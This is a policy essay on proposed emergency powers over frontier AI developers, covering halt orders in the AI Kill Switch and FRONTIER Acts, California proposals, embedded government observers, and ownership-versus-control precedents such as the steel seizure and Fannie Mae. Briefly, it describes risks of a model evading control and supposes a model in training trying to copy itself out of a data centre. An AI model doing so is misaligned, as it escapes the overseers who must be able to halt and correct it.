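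The bill would also miss some developers. It covers a company only if the company offers a model to others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, and developed it with computing that would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. A company that trained a powerful model and sold nothing would be exempt. Read literally, the bill might also exempt a company whose new model had earned nothing the year before. The Secretary must update these definitions every year and could close such gaps, but an official could also use the updates to bring a disfavoured company under the law.

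A company that receives an order must preserve the weights and usage records itself, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary then checks this through an audit, on-site inspection or other forensic review. Under the bill, public records laws do not cover what the company hands over, which protects its secrets from competitors but does little to stop officials from using them.

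The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no end date for an order and doesn't require the Secretary to explain what would end it, so an official seeking concessions could leave an order in place indefinitely unless a court intervened.

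A company that violated an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. If it earned more than that from a model, the fines alone would be less than the income it would lose by obeying. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, so the company probably could not defy it for long.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to a halt order. Under the text from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. Development would naturally include pretraining and reinforcement learning, and internal use would include automated research. An order could cover only part of this work, or apply only until the company installs a specified safeguard.

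The Secretary can act before harm occurs, but must first find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains this as a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The risk qualifies only if the model would contribute by helping with a weapon, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

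Anthropic has proposed a bill with the same figures that would make the Commerce Department effectively the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. A developer has obvious reasons to want a high threshold and a single regulator. Both would also make it harder to stop a model on a pretext, since fewer officials would hold the power and each would have to allege something very serious.

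Every order must name the developer and the model, describe the practices that create the risk, set a timetable and state the criteria for lifting the order. If the company could remove the danger by fixing something, the order must describe the fix. The order also binds anyone who knows about it and helps the developer continue the forbidden work. This would include a cloud company that kept the run going.

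The bill deals with relabelled runs by automatically extending an order to any modified version of the named model, including one the company has fine-tuned (trained further) or merged with another model. The order also covers any later model trained "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs, which would stop a company from using a dangerous model to train a copy. But many developers train new models on text from current ones. If a company did this for all its new models, an order naming one model could halt all of the company's development, unless the Secretary wrote it more narrowly. A safer default would cover only derived models that share the dangerous ability.

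The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination and without a technical assessment. The company gets no warning if the danger seems too urgent to allow one. The order lasts up to 45 days. The company can ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Commerce Department has to show adequate evidence, but the Secretary can choose the hearing officer. A company that applied on the first day could be free of the order by day 37, unless a final order replaced it.

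Courts mostly can't review a provisional order until a final order follows it. The bill preserves claims that the emergency section itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. While the provisional order lasts, the text seems to bar a company from claiming that the Secretary had lawful authority but used it to punish criticism, which is the kind of claim Anthropic won on before Judge Lin. An official who only wanted to do damage could issue a provisional order, let it lapse after 45 days and perhaps never have to defend the evidence in court.

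The Secretary must notify Congress of a provisional order within three days but doesn't have to publish it, which could reduce the political backlash if the company also kept quiet. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order against the same or substantially similar work without materially different facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
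|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | An incident that has occurred | A present or impending risk |
| Training | Not listed | Yes, as "development" |
| How long an order lasts | No limit | Up to 45 days, then up to 90, renewable |
| First challenge | Request to the Secretary, with five days to answer | Department hearing, with a decision within 30 days |
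| Court review | Petition within 60 days of the order | Mostly only after a final order |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |

A better halt law would combine the FRONTIER Act's definitions and expiry dates with the Kill Switch Act's earlier access to a court.

The FRONTIER Act would also bar all federal officers, including the president, from restricting a frontier model by any other means on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid this rule by giving another reason, such as access by foreign nationals. The company would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, which reverses the usual argument about pretext.

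### California and the SAFE AI Act

California has moved towards a shutdown power in stages. According to a 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to maintain the technical ability to shut down a model. Its successor, SB 53, as amended at that point, only required them to disclose information about that ability. In November 2026 the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned with advice from outside experts. It recommends that companies develop verified shutdown protocols and that the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

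Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the state's power would apply when companies refuse to contain systems that go awry. This would help prevent shutdowns on a pretext, because a company could avoid one by containing the system itself, but much would depend on who judges whether it has done enough. Johnson also notes that many people expect Newsom to run for president. There is no sign that Newsom wants the power for that reason, but a governor with national ambitions might gain a lot from shutting down an unpopular company. The California Legislative Analyst's Office has described a proposed ballot initiative that would give authority over frontier developers to a new independent commission, which might lessen the temptation to use the power for political gain.

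The report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. On 7 December, California legislators introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). One bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers may use for self-improvement, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026).

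A cap like this covers automated research, which an order to stop a single training run would miss. But an engineer can use the same model on the same chips to write code for a shopping app or for the next training run, and a regulator may struggle to tell these uses apart. Adjusting the cap every quarter would also give officials regular chances to press companies for favours, although covering five developers at once makes it harder to single one out.

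Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. Stopping a model could mean withdrawing it from customers or ending its training. The sponsors are still asking for comments on the legislative text, so they can still choose between the two.

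Jacobs calls the proposal a floor that states may build on, so a developer could face federal and California orders at once. The FRONTIER Act might allow this too, since its exclusivity rule binds only federal officials and it overrides state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but not shutdowns. A second government could act if the first ignored a real danger, but its officials might also invent a danger to justify an order.

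### What six weeks buys

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

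Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That figure covers only timing, and the extra weeks might still make Anthropic's next model safer, which was the purpose of the delay.

Halting training at one company may gain little time. Suppose three developers would reach a dangerous capability on days 100, 130 and 160. A 45-day halt at the leader moves its date to day 145, but the second developer still gets there on day 130, so the halt gains 30 days. If the leader's other research continues and recovers two-thirds of the lost time, the leader gets there on day 115 and the halt gains 15 days. Halting only the second developer gains nothing, because the leader still gets there on day 100. Halting all three for 45 days gains the full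 45 if their other research also stops and no foreign developer gets there first.

A halt at one company does little to slow a general advance in AI, but it is the kind that helps an official most, because it punishes one developer and rewards its rivals. A halt at every company protects the public better and is a poor way to punish a particular developer. An official who would gain votes from a general halt might still order one on false grounds.

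Under both bills, the government would have to act company by company. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could order only the company that had the incident to act. The FRONTIER Act requires a finding about a particular developer's model, so halting every developer would require a separate order for each, with its own evidence.

Some dangers are specific to one training run. Intruders might have tampered with one company's training code, or a model in training might be trying to copy itself out of the data centre. Halting one company's run could then be very valuable, regardless of rivals' progress. A law could allow single-company halts mainly for such dangers, and require the government to treat similar runs alike when it is concerned about a capability that several developers are about to reach.

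Anthropic's delay is also weak evidence that a leading developer can bear a six-week wait, about as long as a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last. But Anthropic chose the timing and delayed a run that hadn't started. A company forced to stop halfway through a run has already committed its chips and staff, and it can't choose to resume if a rival pulls ahead.

### Shutdown controls as a weakness

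Frazier and Klaassen criticise lawmakers for leaving unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a compliance website, adds that a shutdown procedure may fail if nobody has tested it. A developer can test the shutdown of a training run fairly easily by stopping the run, checking that the latest checkpoint loads correctly, and restarting. Testing the shutdown of a model in use is harder, because customers lose service during the test.

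A shutdown control is also a target for attackers. To be useful in an emergency, it has to work quickly and reach every copy of a model. Someone who stole the password or forged an order could turn off a system that hospitals or banks rely on. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and its suggested milder measures include moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

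The danger would be greatest if the government held a remote switch that worked without the company, but neither bill creates one. Under both, officials send an order and the company carries it out, so its staff can check that the order is genuine. Halting training is also safer than shutting down a model in use, because no customers depend on an unfinished model. If a forged order stopped a run and the checkpoints survived, the developer would lose some time but could resume training.

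## Placing observers inside a developer

A government that has sealed a model or halted a training run still depends on the company to tell it what is happening inside. The proposal's remaining remedy is to place observers there. This leaves the company free to train, sell and hire as before and gives the state only information, though some officials might value that more than money.

### What an observer may do

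The job consists of five legal rights:

- to enter the offices and data centres where the work takes place
- to see systems and records, such as training logs, safety test results and internal messages about them
- to question staff
- to keep copies
- to report to a recipient named in the law

A legislature can write each of the observers' rights broadly or narrowly, and the right to copy needs the most care. An observer allowed to copy anything could copy the model weights, and the state would then hold the readable file that a custody law should keep from it. The law should exclude weights from the right to copy, and observers' computer accounts should not be able to reach them. The law should also cap the number of questions observers may put to a model, to prevent distillation.

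Who the observers report to matters almost as much. If they report to the president's own staff, the president can get inside information about the company without anyone outside that staff knowing, whereas getting it from a court or a technical agency requires a request that leaves a record.

### When an observer becomes a controller

Suppose a developer plans to release a new version of its model on Friday, and the observer thinks the company rushed the safety tests. With only the five rights, the observer can write to the regulator immediately. The release goes ahead unless the regulator issues an order, which requires a trigger and which the company can challenge.

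Suppose the observer can also object, and each objection suspends the release until the company answers it. If each answer takes five days, ten objections in a row would delay the release by 50 days. That is longer than a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last, and it would not require a finding that the model was dangerous.

A right to approve is stronger still, because the observer can block a release by doing nothing, and inaction is hard to challenge in court. The observer can also demand something in return for approval, such as a change in how the assistant answers questions about a political scandal. The observer then has operational control, although nobody has appointed a manager. A closed list should therefore rule out rights to object or approve, and state that an observer's silence has no legal effect.

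Observers can also steer a company without any such right. If their agency can halt the company's next training run, staff may treat a passing remark as an instruction. Requiring observers to put every request for a change in writing would help, as would giving somebody else the power to stop a model. The version of the FRONTIER Act sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan took the second approach, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Private verifiers would report at least twice a year to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. Anyone trying to block a model on a pretext would therefore need to find a cooperative verifier and persuade a judge.

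The draft SAFE AI Act keeps observation and the power to intervene closer together. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal or external use, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. That would allow a quicker response in a real emergency, but a Secretary with a political motive could pressure the evaluators who supply the evidence.

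### Inspectors, examiners and monitors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two at each site. They normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Federal rules entitle them to the same access as regular employees and forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The inspectors report problems to the NRC, which can order the plant to shut down, but they don't run the reactor themselves.

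Their presence does not guarantee that anyone notices a problem in time. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The leak had gone on for years while NRC inspectors were at the plant. The agency's inspector general later found that the NRC had let the owner delay a shutdown for inspection, partly because of the cost.

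Large banks have many more observers. In 2012 The New York Times reported that about 70 staff from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and 40 from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York worked inside JPMorgan Chase. Examiners of national banks can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Yet none of these staff was based in the investment office whose trades lost the bank about $6 billion that year.

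Court settlements provide a model closer to AI. Under Microsoft's 2002 antitrust settlement with the US government, a committee of three software experts had offices on the company's campus and access to its source code, records and staff. The government chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. The settlement barred the government from using the committee's findings as evidence in court, which made the committee less useful to prosecutors but also gave them less reason to misuse it. However, Microsoft had agreed to the arrangement, and a company facing an emergency order might not.

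| Model | People | Who chooses them | Who pays | If they find a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear resident inspectors | Normally two or more per site | The regulator | Plant owners, through fees | The regulator can order a shutdown |
| Examiners at JPMorgan, 2012 | About 110 | The regulators | Mostly banks, through fees | The regulators can issue orders and fines |
| Microsoft's technical committee | Three, plus staff | Both sides | Microsoft | The government must prove its case separately |

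Two inspectors would miss most of what happens at a frontier developer, which may run hundreds of experiments at once. A team of 110 would see more but could also overburden the company. Even 20 observers, each holding two interviews a day, could question 200 researchers every week. Apple complained of a similar burden in 2013, after a judge appointed a monitor in a case about e-book prices. It objected to a bill of about $138,000 for two weeks' work and to requests to interview senior executives who had little to do with e-books. The appeals court let the monitor continue but stressed the limits of the assignment. An AI law could set such limits in advance by capping the number of observers and the hours of staff time they may take.

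### Thirty-one open findings

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed on 10 March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks had. A finding is a written notice of a weakness that the bank must fix. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. When it announced a loss on selling some of them, customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. Several of the findings concerned these weaknesses, including the bank's planning for a sudden loss of deposits and its methods for measuring interest-rate risk.

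In a review published that April, the Federal Reserve acknowledged that its examiners had warned the bank in 2021 about its planning for withdrawals but rated its management satisfactory until the summer of 2022. They then began to prepare a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which a bank commits to fixing problems, but had not finished it when the bank collapsed seven months later.

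So examiners can see a problem, write it down and still not get it fixed. It isn't clear that more power would have helped, because the Federal Reserve could already restrict or fine the bank and was slow to do so. The long list of findings may even have obscured the few that threatened the bank's survival. This is one failure, and banks that fix what examiners find don't make the news, so it can't show how often observation works. But it suggests a small addition to an AI law. When an observer reports a serious danger, the recipient should have to answer in writing within a few days, saying what it will do or why it will do nothing.

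### What the AI proposals would create

Until recently, outsiders saw little of what happens inside AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best third-party assessments lacked features standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It recommends auditing the whole organisation, including how a company uses its models internally and makes decisions about safety.

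In September 2026 the leading developers committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to their training, testing and deployment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes this but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Apollo evaluates models itself, so it has an interest in the terms evaluators get. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. These would cover how a company monitors its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), what it permits them to do, and whether its models behave as intended. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

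A company can limit or end access that it grants voluntarily. In a September letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of organisations asked the Senate to make independent audits mandatory. A compulsory scheme could use either government examiners or licensed private firms.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) calls for federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. It names no author or issuing organisation, so it is hard to tell who would promote it in Congress. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while the company is still building a model. Their work would be limited to national security, excluding content moderation and business decisions. That exclusion would help against a president who wants to change a chatbot's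 political answers.

Other parts of the plan are less specific. "Full access" to AI models could include the weights. Examiners would "identify and address" risks, which may mean giving orders. The plan cites nuclear and bank oversight as its models but doesn't specify how many examiners a company would have, who they would report to, or what would happen to one who misused the job.

The FRONTIER Act relies on private firms. The July version requires each "very large" developer to hire a licensed independent verification organisation for continuing assessment of its safety measures, with access to unredacted material, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the bill, puts the thresholds at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, and the minimum frequency at one assessment every six months. The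 verifier need not work in the developer's office, but its continuing assessments and access to unredacted files effectively make it an observer.

In its August blueprint, ARI (2026) proposes starting with government examiners and bringing in accredited private verifiers only once there is a robust market of them that can resist capture by the companies they check. In an ARI scenario, a fictional developer called Unicorn gives notice 45 days before it starts using a new model internally. The resident examiners already expect this because they have worked alongside Unicorn's staff for months. A separate federal team then arrives to run the tests. Its specialists test for the same danger at every covered developer, so they can tell whether one company's model is unusual. An official who wanted to invent a danger at Unicorn would have to get a false claim past both groups.

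If every large developer had standing observers, officials would also not need an emergency to send them in and could not choose which companies receive them. Observers who already know the systems would be more useful in a crisis than ones who arrive after it has begun, but the state would be watching developers all the time.

### What an abusive official could learn

An official could use observers to collect trade secrets, such as training methods, for a favoured rival or a state project. The official might also want staff records, which could reveal which researchers criticise the government or depend on a visa. Customers' conversations could identify a journalist's sources. An official could also leak embarrassing internal messages just before a company sells shares to the public, even if the messages contained no evidence of a crime.

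| Possible gain | Limit on observers | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Bar on sharing; waiting period before they can join a rival | People remember what they have seen |
| Information about staff | Bar on use for other purposes, such as immigration or tax cases | Investigators can hide where a tip came from |
| Customers' conversations | No access without a court order; company removes names | Removing names may hide a real attacker |
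| Damaging leaks | Criminal penalties; a log of every file opened | The log shows who saw a file, not who leaked it |

A ban on sharing information works only if it is enforced. Federal employees who reveal trade secrets learned at work already risk a year in prison and the loss of their jobs. But in 2014 an employee of the New York Fed passed confidential documents to a former colleague who had moved to Goldman Sachs. Both later pleaded guilty, and Goldman paid New York's banking regulator $50 million.

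The risk of a leak also grows with the size of the team. Suppose each observer has a 1% chance of leaking something in a year, an invented figure, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 2% for two observers, 18% for 20 and 67% for 110. This is a reason to prefer a small team with good access over a large one. A log of what each observer opens would discourage browsing and narrow the list of suspects after a leak, provided the company or a court also keeps a copy.

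The ban on using observers' findings for other purposes does the most to limit what a government could gain by abusing this power. If the government may not use those findings in a tax inquiry, an immigration case or a contract negotiation, it can threaten the company with much less. To make the ban effective, the law could require judges to exclude such evidence unless the government proves that it came from another source. The government could still threaten the company privately, however, and a company under pressure might not report it.

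Both bars depend on observers who can safely refuse an improper request, so it matters who employs them. Most of the AI proposals focus on independence from the companies. A New York State Senate bill would let a state office revoke a verifier's accreditation and bar its employees from working for a frontier developer for a time. The June draft described in *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would allow the government to revoke licences for material failures of independence. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report each year on whether the auditors remain independent of the industry.

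These rules would do little against a government that wants to misuse observers. A verifier that depends on a Commerce Department official for its licence has a reason to please that official. Placing observers in an independent agency may not be enough either, since President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in June 2025. Observers appointed by a court, or by a committee chosen partly by the developer as at Microsoft, would be harder for the government to pressure, but someone would still have to find them. According to the Washington Examiner article, the strongest independent testing comes from a few small organisations that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Those organisations may not want to offend either the companies or the state.

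### Legal limits on compelled access

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. This warrant is easier to get than a criminal search warrant because the agency can rely on a reasonable general plan of inspections instead of evidence against the company.

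Inspectors can enter without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries, but *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) noted that the Supreme Court had recognised only four (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards). Even in those industries, the law must limit the inspectors' discretion under *New York v. Burger* (1987). Courts would probably not add frontier AI to the list soon, because its history of regulation is so short. *Patel* also held that the government normally can't punish a business for refusing to hand over records unless the business has first had a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand.

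Officials can enter without a warrant in a true emergency, but only for as long as the emergency lasts. To keep observers at a company for months, the government would need a warrant, the company's consent or a condition in a licence. If a judge found that the emergency was false, it would provide no lawful basis for the observers' presence, but by then they might have seen everything they came for. An AI law should therefore require a judge's approval within days of the observers' arrival, and require them to return or destroy any copies they made if the judge refuses.

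The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property that it takes. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court applied this to a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. It held, by six votes to three, that the rule was a taking even though the organisers came only part of the time. The limits on their visits affected only how much the state owed. An observer with a permanent desk at an AI company intrudes at least as much as these organisers.

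The Court made exceptions that probably cover most honest uses of observers. Government may enter property to avert an imminent public disaster. It may also make access a condition of a benefit such as a licence or permit, if the access is related to the benefit and roughly proportionate to the risk. The Court expected most health and safety inspections to qualify. Nuclear plants easily fit this second exception because reactors need a licence to operate. An AI developer could point out that it currently needs no licence to train a model. It could also cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where the Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit that the government could make conditional. The government would have a stronger case under a licensing system, such as the one Hashim and colleagues report in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act.

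*Cedar Point* concerned people physically entering land, so its rule may not cover remote access to a company's systems, which the European Commission can demand under the EU's AI Act. Where the rule does apply, it mostly makes access more expensive rather than forbidding it. A court might award very little for the use of a desk and an entry pass, even if the observer learned secrets worth billions.

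In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company's trade secrets, in this case data about its pesticides, were property, and that the government could owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised by law to keep confidential. If Congress barred observers from sharing an AI developer's secrets, a developer whose training methods reached a rival through an observer could probably claim compensation for the loss of the secret, but it would have to prove how the rival got them.

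## Where ownership and operational control begin, and how narrow powers reach them

The proposal's three remedies are meant to stop short of ownership and operational control. Judges can enforce this limit only if they can recognise both. They also need a way to deal with several small orders that are each acceptable but together leave the company with few decisions of its own.

### Testing for ownership and control

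The state owns part of a company if it has a claim on the company's value or votes. Shares normally give it both. An option to buy shares later, a percentage of revenue or a right to appoint a director also counts as ownership. An ordinary loan does not, because the state is owed the same amount however well the company does.

The state has operational control of a company if it can order the company to do more than stop an activity or disclose information. Ordering a company to supply a model to the army is operational control, but ordering it to stop training the model or show its safety tests is not.

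Officials can disguise a command as a ban. For example, an order not to close a factory forces the owner to keep running it. A judge should therefore ask whether the company could comply by doing nothing. A halt order does not give officials control of a developer, because the developer can obey it by leaving its chips idle.

A ban can also come with a condition for lifting it. Suppose a president suspends an AI assistant until the company "corrects" what the assistant tells users about a scandal. The company could comply by keeping the assistant offline, but it would lose its customers, so it would probably change the answers. A ban should count as control if the condition for lifting it has nothing to do with the danger the ban is meant to address.

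Conditions that do concern the danger are harder to classify. If officials suspend a model until the company repairs a safeguard, they are in effect ordering the company to build something. The law can keep such orders narrow by requiring officials to name the danger that must be removed and letting the company choose the repair. It also has to list the few positive duties that the permitted remedies need, such as encrypting the weights or giving observers a password.

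### Four hard cases

In April 1952, during the Korean War, with the steelworkers' union about to strike, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to stay in their jobs and run the mills for the government under his directions. The shareholders still owned the companies, which could go on paying dividends, but Sawyer could now settle the wage dispute on terms the companies had refused. While the Supreme Court considered the case, it barred him from changing pay unless the companies and the union agreed.

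The steel seizure was operational control even though Sawyer used the existing managers, so a law that only forbade the government to appoint managers would not cover it.

The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is closer to the reverse, since it gives the government ownership without formal control. Strada, in *The Shareholder President*, reports that the government agreed in August 2025 to take 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, which made it Intel's largest shareholder. It paid with money it had already committed to Intel under existing programmes. Congress passed no law for the deal, there was no emergency, and the government has set no date for selling. Intel described the stake as passive, with no seat on the board, and the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

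Strada doubts that the two will stay separate. The president can now dismiss the heads of many agencies that regulate companies like Intel, and can therefore use those agencies to protect or exploit the investment. In Strada's hypothetical example, a president facing re-election orders the securities regulator to drop an inquiry into a chemical company because bad news would lower the value of the government's shares. The same conflict would arise if the government owned a tenth of an AI developer. It would lose money by halting that developer's training run, and might make money by halting a rival's.

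A golden share is a special share that lets a government veto certain decisions, usually without any right to profits. The US government got one in US Steel in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. The veto covers plant closures, among other things. The share counts as ownership because it is a claim on votes, and it is also control because vetoing a mill's closure amounts to ordering the mill to keep running. It gave the government more say over US Steel's daily operations than $8.9 billion of Intel stock gave it over Intel's. The Wall Street Journal reported that in September 2025 the administration used the share to stop US Steel from ending production at a mill in Granite City, Illinois.

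The Defense Production Act can give the government control without any shares. Hegseth threatened to use it in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that its legal strength depends on what the government demands:

- **Priority.** Defence buyers regularly use the act to get an ordinary product first, and the power is well established.
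- **Supply without usage restrictions.** The government would argue that Claude is the same product on different terms. Anthropic would argue that the restrictions are part of what it sells, so an unrestricted Claude is a new product that it offers to nobody. By default, the regulations let companies refuse orders for things they don't supply. Rozenshtein thinks the statute's broad wording arguably favours the government.
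- **Retraining.** Removing safeguards from the model itself looks much more like demanding a new product, and might also violate the company's freedom of speech. In the nearest precedent, the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused.

All of these demands are forms of operational control, because complying with any of them would require Anthropic to act. The degree of control varies greatly, from a priority order, which determines whom the company serves first, to a retraining order, which determines what it builds. Rozenshtein also notes that Hegseth didn't need to win in court, because a credible threat might be enough to change the company's behaviour.

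| Case | Claim on value or votes | Power to say what the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 1952 | No | Yes |
| Intel stake, 2025 | Yes | Not formally |
| US Steel golden share, 2025 | Yes, votes | Yes, through vetoes over closures |
| Defense Production Act order | No | Yes |
| Halt order | No | No, if the conditions for lifting it concern the danger |

### Why exclude both, and the case for ownership

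The proposal excludes control because control would let an official use the model, steer its answers and choose its customers. It excludes ownership because shares give the state a financial interest that continues after the emergency ends. Both exclusions are needed, since a ban on ownership alone would have let Truman run the mills and a ban on control alone would allow the Intel stake.

Ownership has advantages over a string of orders. The government would have to pay the shareholders, so Congress would have to find an enormous sum. The government would also be openly responsible, so voters would know whom to blame if a model leaked from a state-owned company. When officials act by order, the company bears most of the cost, and each side can blame the other for a failure.

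*United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) supports part of this argument. In 1943 the government took possession of coal mines to prevent a strike, and the mines' own managers ran them on its behalf. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken Pewee Coal's property and had to cover losses from a wage increase it had ordered. Although the government had bought no shares, it owed the money because it had openly taken possession of the mines, which it does not do when it halts a training run.

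In practice, ownership has not reliably brought payment or public debate. The Intel deal used money that the government had already committed, and the US Steel share cost nothing. Strada contrasts these deals with the stakes that the government took in banks and carmakers in the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress was deeply involved and officials intended to sell the stakes. The openness in 2008 came from Congress rather than from the shares, so a legislature could attach similar conditions to emergency orders, such as payment and public reporting, without the state owning anything.

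### How a conservator came to own the profits

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders so lenders can make more loans. In July 2008 Congress created a new regulator for them, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and allowed it to become their conservator, a temporary manager meant to restore a company to health. The agency took over both that September. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion, and later more. In return it got preferred shares with a 10% annual dividend and an option to buy 79.9% of the ordinary shares for almost nothing. Private shareholders could still hope to receive something if the companies recovered.

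In August 2012, as the companies were returning to profit, the agency and the Treasury changed the contract so that the companies would pay the Treasury all of their net worth above a small reserve every quarter. The agency acted for the companies, so both sides of the agreement were parts of the government, and Congress did not vote on it. The companies paid about $200 billion over the next four years. Shareholders estimated that this was at least $124 billion more than the old dividend would have cost.

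The shareholders sued, and in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) the Supreme Court unanimously rejected their claim that the agency had exceeded its powers. The statute allowed the agency to act in the best interests of the company "or the Agency" and barred courts from restraining a conservator that stayed within its powers. The Court also held that the president may dismiss the agency's director at will, so the agency managing both companies answers to the White House. In a separate contract case, a jury awarded shareholders about $612 million in 2023, about half a percent of their $124 billion estimate, although the two figures measure different losses.

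Seventeen years after the takeover, both companies were still in conservatorship. The case offers little evidence about whether a halt order could grow into control, because the conservator had full control from the start. But it suggests that a government that controls a company can later take its profits without a new law or emergency. An AI law should therefore forbid the state from gaining a financial interest, whether by contract or by seizure, and should not let officials justify an order by their own agency's interests.

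### Ninety days at a time

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US Energy Department order power plants to run during an emergency. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), orders that may conflict with environmental rules expire within 90 days but can be renewed. A legislature might reasonably regard this as a narrow power, since the department gets no shares or revenue and each order is short-lived.

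The Department of Energy once rarely used its emergency power under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. POWER, a trade magazine, cites a congressional report that found 20 events between 2000 and June 2025 in which the department used the power, 11 of them involving weather. Since May 2025 the department has issued more than 40 orders. One event can produce several orders, so the counts are not quite comparable, but the increase is large. The grid operators had not asked for the May 2025 orders, which stopped plants in Michigan and Pennsylvania from closing.

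The main owner of the Michigan plant, a coal plant called J.H. Campbell, is Consumers Energy, which had planned since 2021 to close it on 31 May 2025. The Department of Energy ordered it to stay open, finding an emergency caused by a shortage of electricity, a shortage of generating facilities "and other causes" (*Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing*, 2026). It then issued a new order each time the last one expired. This is operational control because the owner must act to comply.

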